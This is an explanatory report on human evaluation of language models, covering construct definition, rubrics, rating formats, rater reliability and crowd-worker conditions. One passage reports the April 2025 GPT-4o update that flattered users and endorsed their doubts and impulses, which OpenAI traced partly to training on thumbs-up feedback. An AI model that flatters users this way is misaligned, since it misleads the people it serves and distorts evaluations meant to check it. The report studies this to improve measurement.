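# Data quality and measurement validity in human evaluation of large language models

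## How human ratings become a verdict on a language model

In human evaluation, people judge a large language model by rating, comparing or checking its answers. A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes replies to what users type. The people judging it, called raters, may be paid crowd workers, ordinary users or professionals in the relevant field. Their judgments determine models' positions in public rankings and influence decisions to release products. Developers also use these judgments to set up the automated graders that now do much of the evaluation.

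### Why people do the judging

A program can check a sum or run code against a set of tests. Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, because nobody can list in advance every good summary of a report or every good reply to a worried patient. Simple automated metrics, such as counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are a poor substitute. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) say that evaluations of generated text have to rely on people because these metrics correlate only weakly with human judgment.

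GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, contains tasks that are hard to grade against an answer key. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, that takes a professional seven hours on average. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) judged automatic grading too difficult to use as their main measure, so they had specialists in each occupation compare unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. A single comparison took more than an hour.

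Costs like that explain the appeal of the automated judge, a language model that grades other models' answers in place of people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), for instance, keeps GDPval's blinded comparison but uses language models as the judges. Yet researchers usually justify trusting an automated judge by comparing it with human judgment. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), human annotators scored a sample of 432 outputs, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.87, and on that basis the judge graded the whole benchmark. *QQJ* (2026) proposes a more scalable form of evaluation but still treats human judgment as the reference standard. Any fault in the human ratings therefore carries over to the automated scores that researchers check against them. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) raise this as their first objection to automated judges in *Neither Valid nor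 Reliable?*, arguing that agreement with people is weak evidence if the people's ratings were not valid.

### What the ratings are for

Human ratings have four main uses, and a set of ratings that suits one may be unfit for another. The most visible use is comparing models. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, more than 2,000 people in Britain and the United States tried them blind within a day, in nearly 2,900 head-to-head conversations. Developers also use ratings to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, to train models to produce more of what raters liked, and to calibrate automated judges. This report covers evaluation, and discusses training only where it affects what an evaluation can show.

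In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal, and OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favor agreeable answers. The company also normally used thumbs-up rates as one measure in user trials. If users lean toward agreeable answers, training on their clicks makes a model more agreeable, and a trial that counts the same clicks will record the change as an improvement.

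### From prompt to published claim

The process that leads from a prompt to a published verdict on a model has seven parts: the prompt, the answers, the rating instructions, the rater, the recorded score, the aggregation and the claim. One of GDPval's tasks for accountants, preparing a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour, can illustrate them.

Someone first has to choose the prompts, and prompts that are easier, tidier or narrower than real use will distort the result no matter how carefully people rate the answers. GDPval's prompts, for example, supply all the context a task needs, whereas part of office work is figuring out what needs to be done. When Patwardhan and colleagues reduced the context, the models did worse.

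The answers vary by chance, since a model can produce a good statement on one attempt and a bad one on the next, so Patwardhan and colleagues collected three from each model for every task. The answers also depend on the tools a model has. The team ran Anthropic's Claude through its user interface to get its file-handling features and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code tool, so the scores apply to the models with those particular tools. The blinding was also incomplete, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

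Raters next need instructions. An accountant comparing two statements has to know whether correct totals count for more than a clear layout. The property that the evaluators want to measure, such as factual accuracy or usefulness to a patient, is called the construct, and nobody can observe it directly. The instructions translate it into criteria, which are stated standards that a rater can use to judge an answer. A rubric is a written set of criteria with rules for scoring each one. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a survey of twenty years of human evaluation that found criteria defined inconsistently or not at all. Even a simple question can be ambiguous. Elangovan and colleagues borrow the example of asking whether an image contains a dog, where raters may wonder whether a toy dog, half a dog or a wolf counts.

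Raters bring their own knowledge and attention, along with whatever they have heard about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models after reading a page that described it accurately, as stronger than it was, or as weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description made no difference to the quality of the work that people and models produced together, which depended on the model they had actually used.

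A recorded score reduces the rater's judgment to a number or a choice, and the same person may not give the same score twice. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study from research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. They also cite work in which people rated very good and very bad items more consistently than those in the middle, which is a problem when two strong models differ only slightly.

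Evaluators then combine the individual judgments into a single score. For GDPval's main charts, three graders judged each of a model's three answers to a task, which made nine comparisons per task across 220 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the human professional in 47.6% of cases. This figure would have been lower if the team had counted a tie as half a win. A single figure also doesn't show that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy.

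The last step in turning ratings into a verdict is making a claim about the model. Patwardhan and colleagues write that the best models are "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality", which fits their test of self-contained computer tasks with one attempt at each. A headline saying that AI can replace accountants would need evidence about everything else accountants do. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what the claim is, what the developer tested, and what evidence connects the two. Claims can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its published results for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

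### Noise and shared bias

Problems along the chain introduce two kinds of error into the ratings, noise and shared bias. Noise is unsystematic variation, such as when one rater is tired or another hesitates between a 4 and a 5, and it averages out as independent ratings accumulate. Shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, so collecting more ratings does not remove it.

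*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to illustrate the difference between random error and bias. Each ruler reading equals the person's true height plus some error, and the average of many readings approaches the true height if the ruler is not biased. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of an inflated average.

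A rating of a model's answer works in the same way:

rating = true quality + shared bias + noise

Suppose that model A is truly 0.2 points better than model B on a 7-point scale, and that single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, meaning that they typically fall about 1.5 points from their average. If evaluators collect 400 independent ratings per model, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical error in the measured gap due to noise, is √(1.5²/400 + 1.5²/400), or about 0.11. Model A would come out ahead in about 97 of 100 such studies, but in roughly half of all such studies its lead would fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

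If raters also give B a bonus of 0.3 points because its answers are longer, and length is not part of the construct, then the measured difference approaches 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 as evaluators add ratings, so more ratings do not correct the error.

| Ratings per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B comes out ahead: noise only | Chance that B comes out ahead: noise and length bonus |
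|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 17% | 68% |
| 400 | 0.11 | 3% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Collecting more ratings is a good solution when noise is the only problem. But when the length bonus puts the wrong model ahead, a larger study is more likely to pick that model, and its margin of error will be smaller because it only accounts for noise.

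Whether a shared bias does damage depends on how the ratings are used. If raters scored both models 0.3 points too high, the error would cancel when the models were compared. But if a company had decided to release any model scoring above 5, the same error could lead it to release a model that would otherwise have fallen short.

### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same answers give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. Chehbouni and colleagues, following a long tradition in the social sciences, link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. Evaluators commonly report inter-rater agreement, which bears on reliability because it captures how often different raters give an answer the same rating, or how close their ratings are.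 Inter-rater agreement would not reveal the length bonus in the example above, because raters who all reward long answers agree as much as before, and perhaps more, since they share another reason to prefer the same answers.

Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* uses a bathroom scale to show that a reliable measurement can still be invalid. Averaging repeated readings from the scale gives a more reliable figure, but that figure is still a weight, which is no use if the aim was to measure height. Low reliability is also a problem, because ratings that are mostly noise cannot be a good measure of anything.

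*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation close to zero between experts' and crowd workers' average scores for the same summaries. The study used 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems about the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts' average fluency score was 1.7 for that summary and 5.0 for a clean summary of the same story, while the crowd workers' averages were 2.8 and 3.4.

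Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalyzed the data and found that the crowd workers' scores were too consistent to have come from random clicking. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the reliability of the crowd's average scores was 0.82 to 0.83, depending on the quality rated, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts. Both would pass an ordinary reliability check, but the crowd's scores were useless for ranking the 16 systems. They varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary. The system accounted for about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts.

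The analysis shows that two groups with the same instructions can each be consistent and still measure different things, so readers cannot tell from a report of "high agreement among human raters" what the raters agreed about. But it rests on a single dataset, and Narayanan could not identify what caused the split. It also does not prove that the experts were right. They saw one another's first-round scores before rating a second time, which may account for part of their agreement.

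Validity needs other kinds of evidence, which are harder to get. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers can often only argue conceptually that their raters and rules should produce valid ratings. But some checks are possible, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several from the social sciences, including whether the criteria cover the whole construct, whether scores vary with something that should be irrelevant, and whether they predict outcomes that should follow from the construct. They add that evaluators have to repeat these checks whenever they use an instrument for a new purpose. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment that shows why. Participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Their preference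 was good evidence of which menu people would like, but not of which would save them time.

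## Writing the question that raters answer

Evaluators often ask people to rate an answer's "quality" or "helpfulness" without explaining what the word covers. One rater may then reward correct facts and another a short, friendly reply, and the average mixes these judgments in unknown proportions. To avoid this, evaluators have to define the construct and make sure raters know what the user needed. They also have to choose a response format that fits the claim they want to make.

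### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. The first level, the background concept, is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. Evaluators narrow it to an explicit definition, called the systematized concept. They then use the definition to develop measurement instruments, such as the rating instructions and the rule for combining ratings. Applying the instruments to a set of answers produces the scores.

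Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". Evaluators might limit it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition that mentions dehumanizing or offensive associations. Raters could still interpret that definition in many ways, so the evaluators next list patterns that a rater can point to in a text, such as a phrase that equates a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the text's score.

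The evaluators write the instructions and decide who will do the counting only after that. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowd workers cost less but may need more training. The instructions should define each pattern, give examples and counterexamples, and explain how the pattern can appear in different contexts. A pilot study then reveals ambiguities, which may require the evaluators to revisit the definition.

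The same steps work for "helpfulness". Suppose a company wants to evaluate answers to questions about how to use its software. People might call such an answer helpful because it is correct, quick to read or encouraging. The company could define helpfulness more narrowly, as whether a person with no training can complete the task by following the answer alone. Raters would follow each answer on a test computer and record whether they completed the task, and the score would be the share of answers with which they did. This definition leaves out encouragement, but readers can see the omission and object to it.

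Many people outside the field can dispute a definition, but few can review a scoring procedure. Wallach and colleagues consider this a main reason to write the definition down before building the instrument. In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might point out that the list omits a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". Without that objection, every rater who followed the list would let such text pass.

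When evaluators don't define a term, raters have to define it themselves. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, gave crowd workers only a general description of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide whether a factually true generalization about a group counted.

### Two decades of undefined criteria

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers with human evaluations, published at the specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. They omitted the criterion's definition in 279 evaluations, the question put to raters in 311, and the criterion's name in 98.

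The names that papers gave their criteria were a poor guide to what raters had judged. Howcroft and colleagues counted 204 different names and concluded that they stood for 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" corresponded to 15 criteria or combinations of criteria, including grammaticality, readability and resemblance to human writing. Two papers that both report fluency scores may therefore have measured different things.

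Fifty of the questions also asked about several criteria at once, as in "how grammatical and readable is this text?" A rater who sees a grammatical but hard-to-read paragraph has to decide how much each criterion counts, and raters will decide differently. Asking about each criterion separately removes the need to weigh them.

The figure of 71 is uncertain, because the team often had to guess what a paper had measured. When its members independently classified the criteria in ten papers, their agreement was only 0.12 to 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They blamed this partly on missing information in the papers.

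Later surveys show at most a partial improvement. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand and used a language model to extend the analysis to more than 1,800 papers from 2023 to 2025. Most papers named the criteria that raters used, but only about half included guidelines for the raters or justified the choice of criteria. Actual reporting is probably worse, because the team gave credit for any information, however thin. The two surveys cover different conferences and use different checklists, so they cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that researchers now name their criteria more often and still frequently fail to explain them.

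Researchers already have a shared vocabulary for quality criteria. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) sorted the criteria in 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025 using a published taxonomy of 111 criteria, to which they had to add six. The share of these papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share using automated judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Switching to automatic methods has not solved the problem of definition, because researchers often report general-purpose metrics without specifying which quality those metrics are meant to measure.

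### When the prompt leaves too much out

Even a well-defined criterion is hard to apply when the rater does not know what the user needed. For example, a list of coffee's benefits may be a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" for most people but a bad one for somebody with high blood pressure.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, found underspecified prompts throughout five collections used to test language models. They used GPT-4o to label 3,580 prompts, allowing more than one label per prompt. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information. Three language models all labelled 1,881 of the prompts as needing more context for a good answer. The models then generated follow-up questions, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, and possible replies. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the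 follow-up questions important.

The team next compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the added context; in the second, only the evaluators did; and in the third, both the evaluators and the models did. For each model pair and condition, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Automated judges did the same task. The results for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash were as follows.

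| Who saw the context | Human raters: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins / ties | Automated judges: GPT-4o wins / Gemini wins / ties |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% / 11% | 39% / 53% / 8% |
| Evaluators only | 41% / 51% / 9% | 54% / 46% / under 1% |
| Evaluators and models | 53% / 33% / 14% | 68% / 32% / under 1% |

Giving context to automated judges was enough to change which model won, but giving it to human raters made almost no difference until the models also had the context and could write different answers. When the models lack the context, ratings measure the quality of their default answers. When they have it, ratings measure how well they adapt to a particular user, so a ranking on one does not support a claim about the other.

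The human results come from small samples. After the team dropped examples without a majority verdict, Gemini's lead without context was 40 wins to 33, which could easily be chance, and GPT-4o's lead with full context was 48 to 30. The ranking of a second pair, Google's Gemma 2 and AI21's Jamba 1.5, reversed in the same way. In the third pair, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed ahead of Meta's Llama 3.1 throughout.

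Human raters also agreed more when they saw context. The share of judgments that matched the majority rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Evaluators also cited surface features such as style less often, by 5 to 7 points. But raters who saw the context had to check, before judging, whether each answer met each of the user's stated needs. This check may have produced part of the effect that Malaviya and colleagues attribute to context.

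Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, started instead from answers that people had already disagreed about. They used the existing collections MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). They counted preferences as diverging when raters favored different answers, but left out pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By that standard, preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

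The authors then read samples of these pairs and recorded why the raters might have disagreed, sometimes giving several causes for one pair. The most common cause was length and detail, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32% of cases, and prompts with several valid readings in 20% and 22%. One such prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server, and one answer described the server in the first person while the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of cases.

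Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in what people want and should not be treated as noise. Their evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the text rather than asking the raters. Their agreement with each other about the causes was also moderate, at about 0.6 after correcting for chance. Still, their categories are useful because each has a different remedy. If a prompt has two readings, evaluators can add context or instruct raters to accept either. If raters disagree about length, evaluators can specify how much detail the intended reader wants. If raters disagree about which of two poems is more beautiful, an instruction can settle it only by deciding whose taste counts, and reporting the split is more informative.

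When a prompt is ambiguous, evaluators also have to decide how to treat a model that asks the user what they meant. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an automated judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. Either response can be right, depending on the product, so the instructions should state which one the evaluators want. Raters with professional knowledge need this instruction too, since missing context also affects physicians who grade answers for HealthBench.

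### Choosing a response format

On a rating scale, the rater scores one answer at a time, for instance from 1 to 5. A new model then needs only its own ratings, and a company can set a minimum score for release. However, a 4 from a strict rater may mean the same as a 5 from a lenient one. Rating scales are also vulnerable to the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the judgment of a particular trait. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people tend to find easily read statements truer, which is a problem because language models produce such fluent text. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals nonetheless used an overall rating scale to judge whether answers were factually correct and complete.

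In a pairwise comparison, the rater only chooses the better of two answers, so a strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice. But the result is only relative, so one of two dangerous answers can still win. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for 4 answers to 28 for 8 and 190 for 20. Large leaderboards collect only some of the possible comparisons and combine them with a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry.

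Evaluators also have to decide whether to allow ties. If they don't, a rater who sees no difference has to guess or fall back on something irrelevant, such as length. If they do, they have to decide how to count ties, which can be a large share of the votes on some questions in HUMAINE. A tie can mean that the answers are equally good or that the rater could not tell, so it helps to offer these as separate options.

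Translation researchers often have raters mark errors in the text. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a rater highlights each error and records its type and severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a version in which a major error adds 5 points to the penalty, a minor error adds 1 and a punctuation error adds 0.1. A translation with one major error, two minor errors and a misplaced comma therefore has a penalty of 5 + 2 + 0.1 = 7.1. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), which is simpler, the rater highlights errors and marks their severity but not their type, then enters an overall score directly.

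Marked errors show developers what went wrong, which a bare score does not. But marking them is slow, and MQM usually requires professionals. Some researchers reduce the cost by having software mark likely errors first. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study in which this cut the ESA budget by 24% and raised the number of errors marked per passage from 0.5 to 1.6. Most of the saving came from letting raters skip passages that appeared error-free. However, raters may overlook errors that the software missed.

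A rubric of yes/no criteria divides the judgment into smaller questions. To measure how complete a summary is, evaluators can list the facts in a reference summary and have raters check for each one. The score is the share of facts found. Elangovan and colleagues expect this to be more consistent than asking raters to score completeness from 1 to 5, because raters no longer have to convert an impression into a number. However, someone has to write the list for every prompt, and the method does not suit qualities of the text as a whole, such as coherence.

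Yes/no questions can also look more reliable than they are. When Mei and colleagues tested their coders on five papers, the coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions, 69% of single-choice questions with several options, and 53% of questions that allowed more than one answer. But people who guess agree more often when there are fewer options. After a correction for chance, the figures were 0.51, 0.52 and 0.46, so yes/no questions no longer had an advantage over single-choice questions.

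### Experiments that compare formats

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had four groups of five people judge the same eight texts, each group using a different method. The texts were answers to a workplace question about listening tests, a good one and a bad one from each of four models. One group rated texts from 1 to 5, another answered yes/no questions, a third compared texts in pairs, and the fourth chose the best and worst of four texts. All participants could also comment in writing and in an interview.

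GPT-4 came first overall in every format, and Mistral 7B came last. Of the two models in between, Aleph Alpha's Luminous Base ranked higher in the pairwise comparisons, and Llama 2 ranked higher in the other three formats. GPT-4's first place depended on averaging the good and bad texts. Both of its answers were decent, while other models' best answers often scored higher and their worst scored much lower.

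The formats differed more clearly in the time they took.

| Format | Average minutes per person | People needed to compare four models (estimate) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes/no questions | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Popp and colleagues recommend the rating scale as the most economical format. The measured times support a modest version of that advice, since pairwise comparisons took a little over twice as long. Most of the difference in cost comes from the estimated number of people needed, and that estimate is hard to trust because only five people tried each format. The comparison was also uneven, because the group choosing the best and worst texts judged only two criteria while the others judged ten.

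The interviews showed that participants had trouble interpreting the criteria, a problem that no format had solved. The two main criteria were honesty and comprehensibility. The researchers had defined honesty as a combination of correctness, adherence to the source text, relevance and completeness, but nine of the 20 participants had difficulty deciding whether a text was honest. They thought honesty depended on the author's intentions, which they had no way of knowing. Participants also struggled to separate readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability, even with written definitions of all four. The researchers learned about the field's efforts to standardize such definitions only after the study.

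In a larger experiment, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers in two formats, with two students per pair. The students rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better answer or "none". They also recorded how large the difference was. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

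Neither format produced clearly better agreement between students. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, which counts against the common assumption that preferences are more reliable. But when the researchers converted each student's two ratings into a preference, it matched the student's directly stated preference in only 60% of cases and favored the opposite answer in 12%. The items that students disagreed about also differed between the two formats.

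Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and preferences may measure different things. This is possible, particularly when raters decide for themselves what quality means. But people also contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, as the research on recommendation systems described earlier found. The students never repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. It does show that evaluators should not switch formats during a study or pool ratings and preferences as if they were interchangeable.

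Detailed error marking does not guarantee agreement either. Almaghout and colleagues examined MQM annotations for 70 language pairs and ESA annotations for 14. Agreement between human raters mostly fell below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Raters disagreed more about minor errors than about major ones, which is a problem because good translation systems often differ only in their minor errors. In one of the MQM collections, raters hardly ever agreed on which passages were free of errors.

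Raters appeared to agree with each other more under ESA, perhaps because they enter the final score themselves, so small differences in marking do not accumulate. But the two schemes covered different texts, languages and raters, so the study cannot isolate the effect of format. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to doing so, in which raters who applied MQM to two translations side by side agreed more about which was better than raters who annotated each translation separately.

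Agreement was unusually high for Egyptian Arabic, at above 0.90. The instructions told raters to give zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety, and about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human raters consistently gave these translations zero, while the automated judges gave them high marks. The high agreement reflects a clear rule that applied to many of the answers, not a greater ability to judge Egyptian Arabic in general.

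### Rewriting an accuracy question

"Rate this answer's accuracy from 1 to 7" has most of the weaknesses described so far. It does not define accuracy, explain the difference between a 4 and a 5, or tell raters how to handle doubtful cases. Suppose a school wants to compare two models that answer students' history questions. Asked "Who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11, and when?", one model replies that Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the Moon on July 20, 1969, four days after launch. Almost everything in the reply is true, but Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon with Armstrong while Collins stayed in orbit. One rater might give the reply a 5 because most of the facts are right, and another might give it a 2 because the student would learn the wrong name.

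The school first has to choose a definition. It might decide that an answer is accurate to the extent that its factual claims agree with a reference sheet prepared by a history teacher. Completeness and style are then separate criteria with their own questions. The instruction could read:

> Check each factual claim in the answer against the reference sheet. Mark every claim that is false. An error is major if it gives the student a wrong answer to the question asked. Any other error is minor. Ignore style, length and missing information.

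The marked errors determine the score. Four levels are enough here, because each corresponds to something that the rater can point to.

| Score | What the rater found |
|---|---|
| 4 | No false claims |
| 3 | One minor error and no major errors |
| 2 | Two or more minor errors and no major errors |
| 1 | At least one major error |

The answer that names Collins now scores 1, whichever rater checks it. Another answer that correctly names Armstrong and Aldrin but puts the launch on July 15 instead of July 16 scores 3, because the student did not ask about the launch.

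Raters need rules for doubtful cases. A sensible rule is to accept any claim that is true on an ordinary reading. For example, Armstrong stepped onto the Moon late on July 20 in Florida, when it was already July 21 in London, so either date counts as correct unless the answer attaches it to the wrong time zone. If the reference sheet does not cover a claim, raters can spend up to five minutes looking for a reliable source. If they find none, they mark the claim "could not check" and pass it to a second person. A refusal contains no false claims and would otherwise earn a perfect score, so raters mark it "no claims" and the school reports such answers separately.

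The new scale can penalize long answers because they have more opportunities for minor errors. An answer with two minor errors in forty claims scores lower than an answer with one minor error in three claims. If raters also record the number of claims, the school can calculate the error rate and check whether the ranking changes. If the school keeps the marked errors, it can also apply a different formula later without collecting new ratings.

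Before the main study, the school should test the instructions on a small set of answers. Elangovan and colleagues describe a three-stage procedure in which raters pick out cases they find ambiguous, the evaluators decide some of those cases and add them to the instructions as examples, and the rating then begins. It also helps to have two history teachers score the same answers independently and discuss every difference. The definition needs work if they disagree about whether an error is major, but not if one of them missed a false date. Changing a rule after the main rating has begun also changes the question, so raters have to score the earlier answers again.

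## Recruiting and screening non-expert raters

Clear instructions help only if raters have the knowledge and time to follow them. Most people who rate language models are not specialists. Some are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Others work for contractors that AI companies hire, or are ordinary users of a product. Non-specialists cost less than specialists and are easier to find, and for some questions they are also the better choice.

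### What non-experts can judge

Non-experts can report their own reactions, such as which of two answers they prefer, whether an explanation was clear and whether its tone felt condescending. If a hospital wants to know whether patients find a leaflet clear, a patient's rating is better evidence than a doctor's guess. But most patients can't tell whether the dose in the leaflet is right, and confident, well-organized text may persuade them that it is. They can check facts if someone gives them a reliable reference, like the history teacher's sheet in the Apollo 11 example, because they only have to compare two texts.

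It is not always obvious which qualities need an expert rater. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites research in which crowd workers had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repetitive but could rate other qualities.

Even judging short stories turned out to be hard. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had MTurk workers and three English teachers rate stories from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a writing prompt. The workers had to have good records on the platform and live in English-speaking countries. Each of the 200 prompts had one story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed from the prompt. Three people rated each story. New groups of workers rated the human stories on three different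 days.

| Raters and what they saw | Coherence: human / GPT-2 | Relevance: human / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
| Workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind of story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

Workers who saw only one kind of story scored GPT-2 almost as high as the human writers. The difference became clear to them when they saw both kinds together, but the teachers noticed it without the comparison. Three teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork gave similar results.

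Part of the teachers' advantage may have come from practice, though. The same teachers rated all 400 stories, with a week between the two kinds, so they could judge the second set against the first. They also said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most workers rated only one or two.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 MTurk workers to tell human from machine writing. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3. With either model, they said they were sure of about half their answers. The researchers then gave another 1,170 workers one of three kinds of brief training. The most effective kind, three practice texts with explanations, raised accuracy only to about 55%.

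Raters who cannot identify a text's author may still be able to judge its quality, since two equally good texts may be impossible to tell apart. The workers' reasons are more worrying, because in a sample of 150 explanations, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments on content. Fluent models make few errors of form, so raters who look mainly for those errors will miss most of a text's flaws.

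Recognizing text from language models has not become easier as the models have improved. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites later research in which people did only slightly better than chance. Some researchers have stopped using crowd workers for such judgments. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) describes a team that hired 15 theater and film professionals to evaluate screenplays written with a language model.

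### Pay, time and working conditions

Crowd platforms usually pay a fixed amount per task, so a worker who reads carefully earns less per hour than one who skims. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 per story, or about $14 an hour for someone who spends 50 to 55 seconds on each. The teachers took about 70 seconds per human story. MTurk's records overstated how long workers spent, because the clock kept running while a task sat open in another browser tab. One worker's recorded average was six minutes, but the actual average was 22 seconds. When the researchers estimated the real times from the gaps between submissions, they found that about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds.

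*Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites estimates that MTurk workers earned $2 to $5 an hour on average. *Testing the testing effect on prolific* cites evidence that fair pay reduces dropout and improves engagement. But higher pay can attract careless workers. *The Next Chapter* (2023) quotes an MTurk worker as saying that many workers use browser plugins to hoard tasks. Evaluators can counter this by capping the number of tasks per person. They should also check whether crowd workers save much money. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, rating 200 stories cost $144 with MTurk workers and $187.50 with teachers from the researchers' own networks.

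Contracted raters have described similar pressures. In *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated* (2023), Bloomberg reported that contract workers reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes for some tasks. Google replied that its suppliers employed these workers and determined their working conditions.

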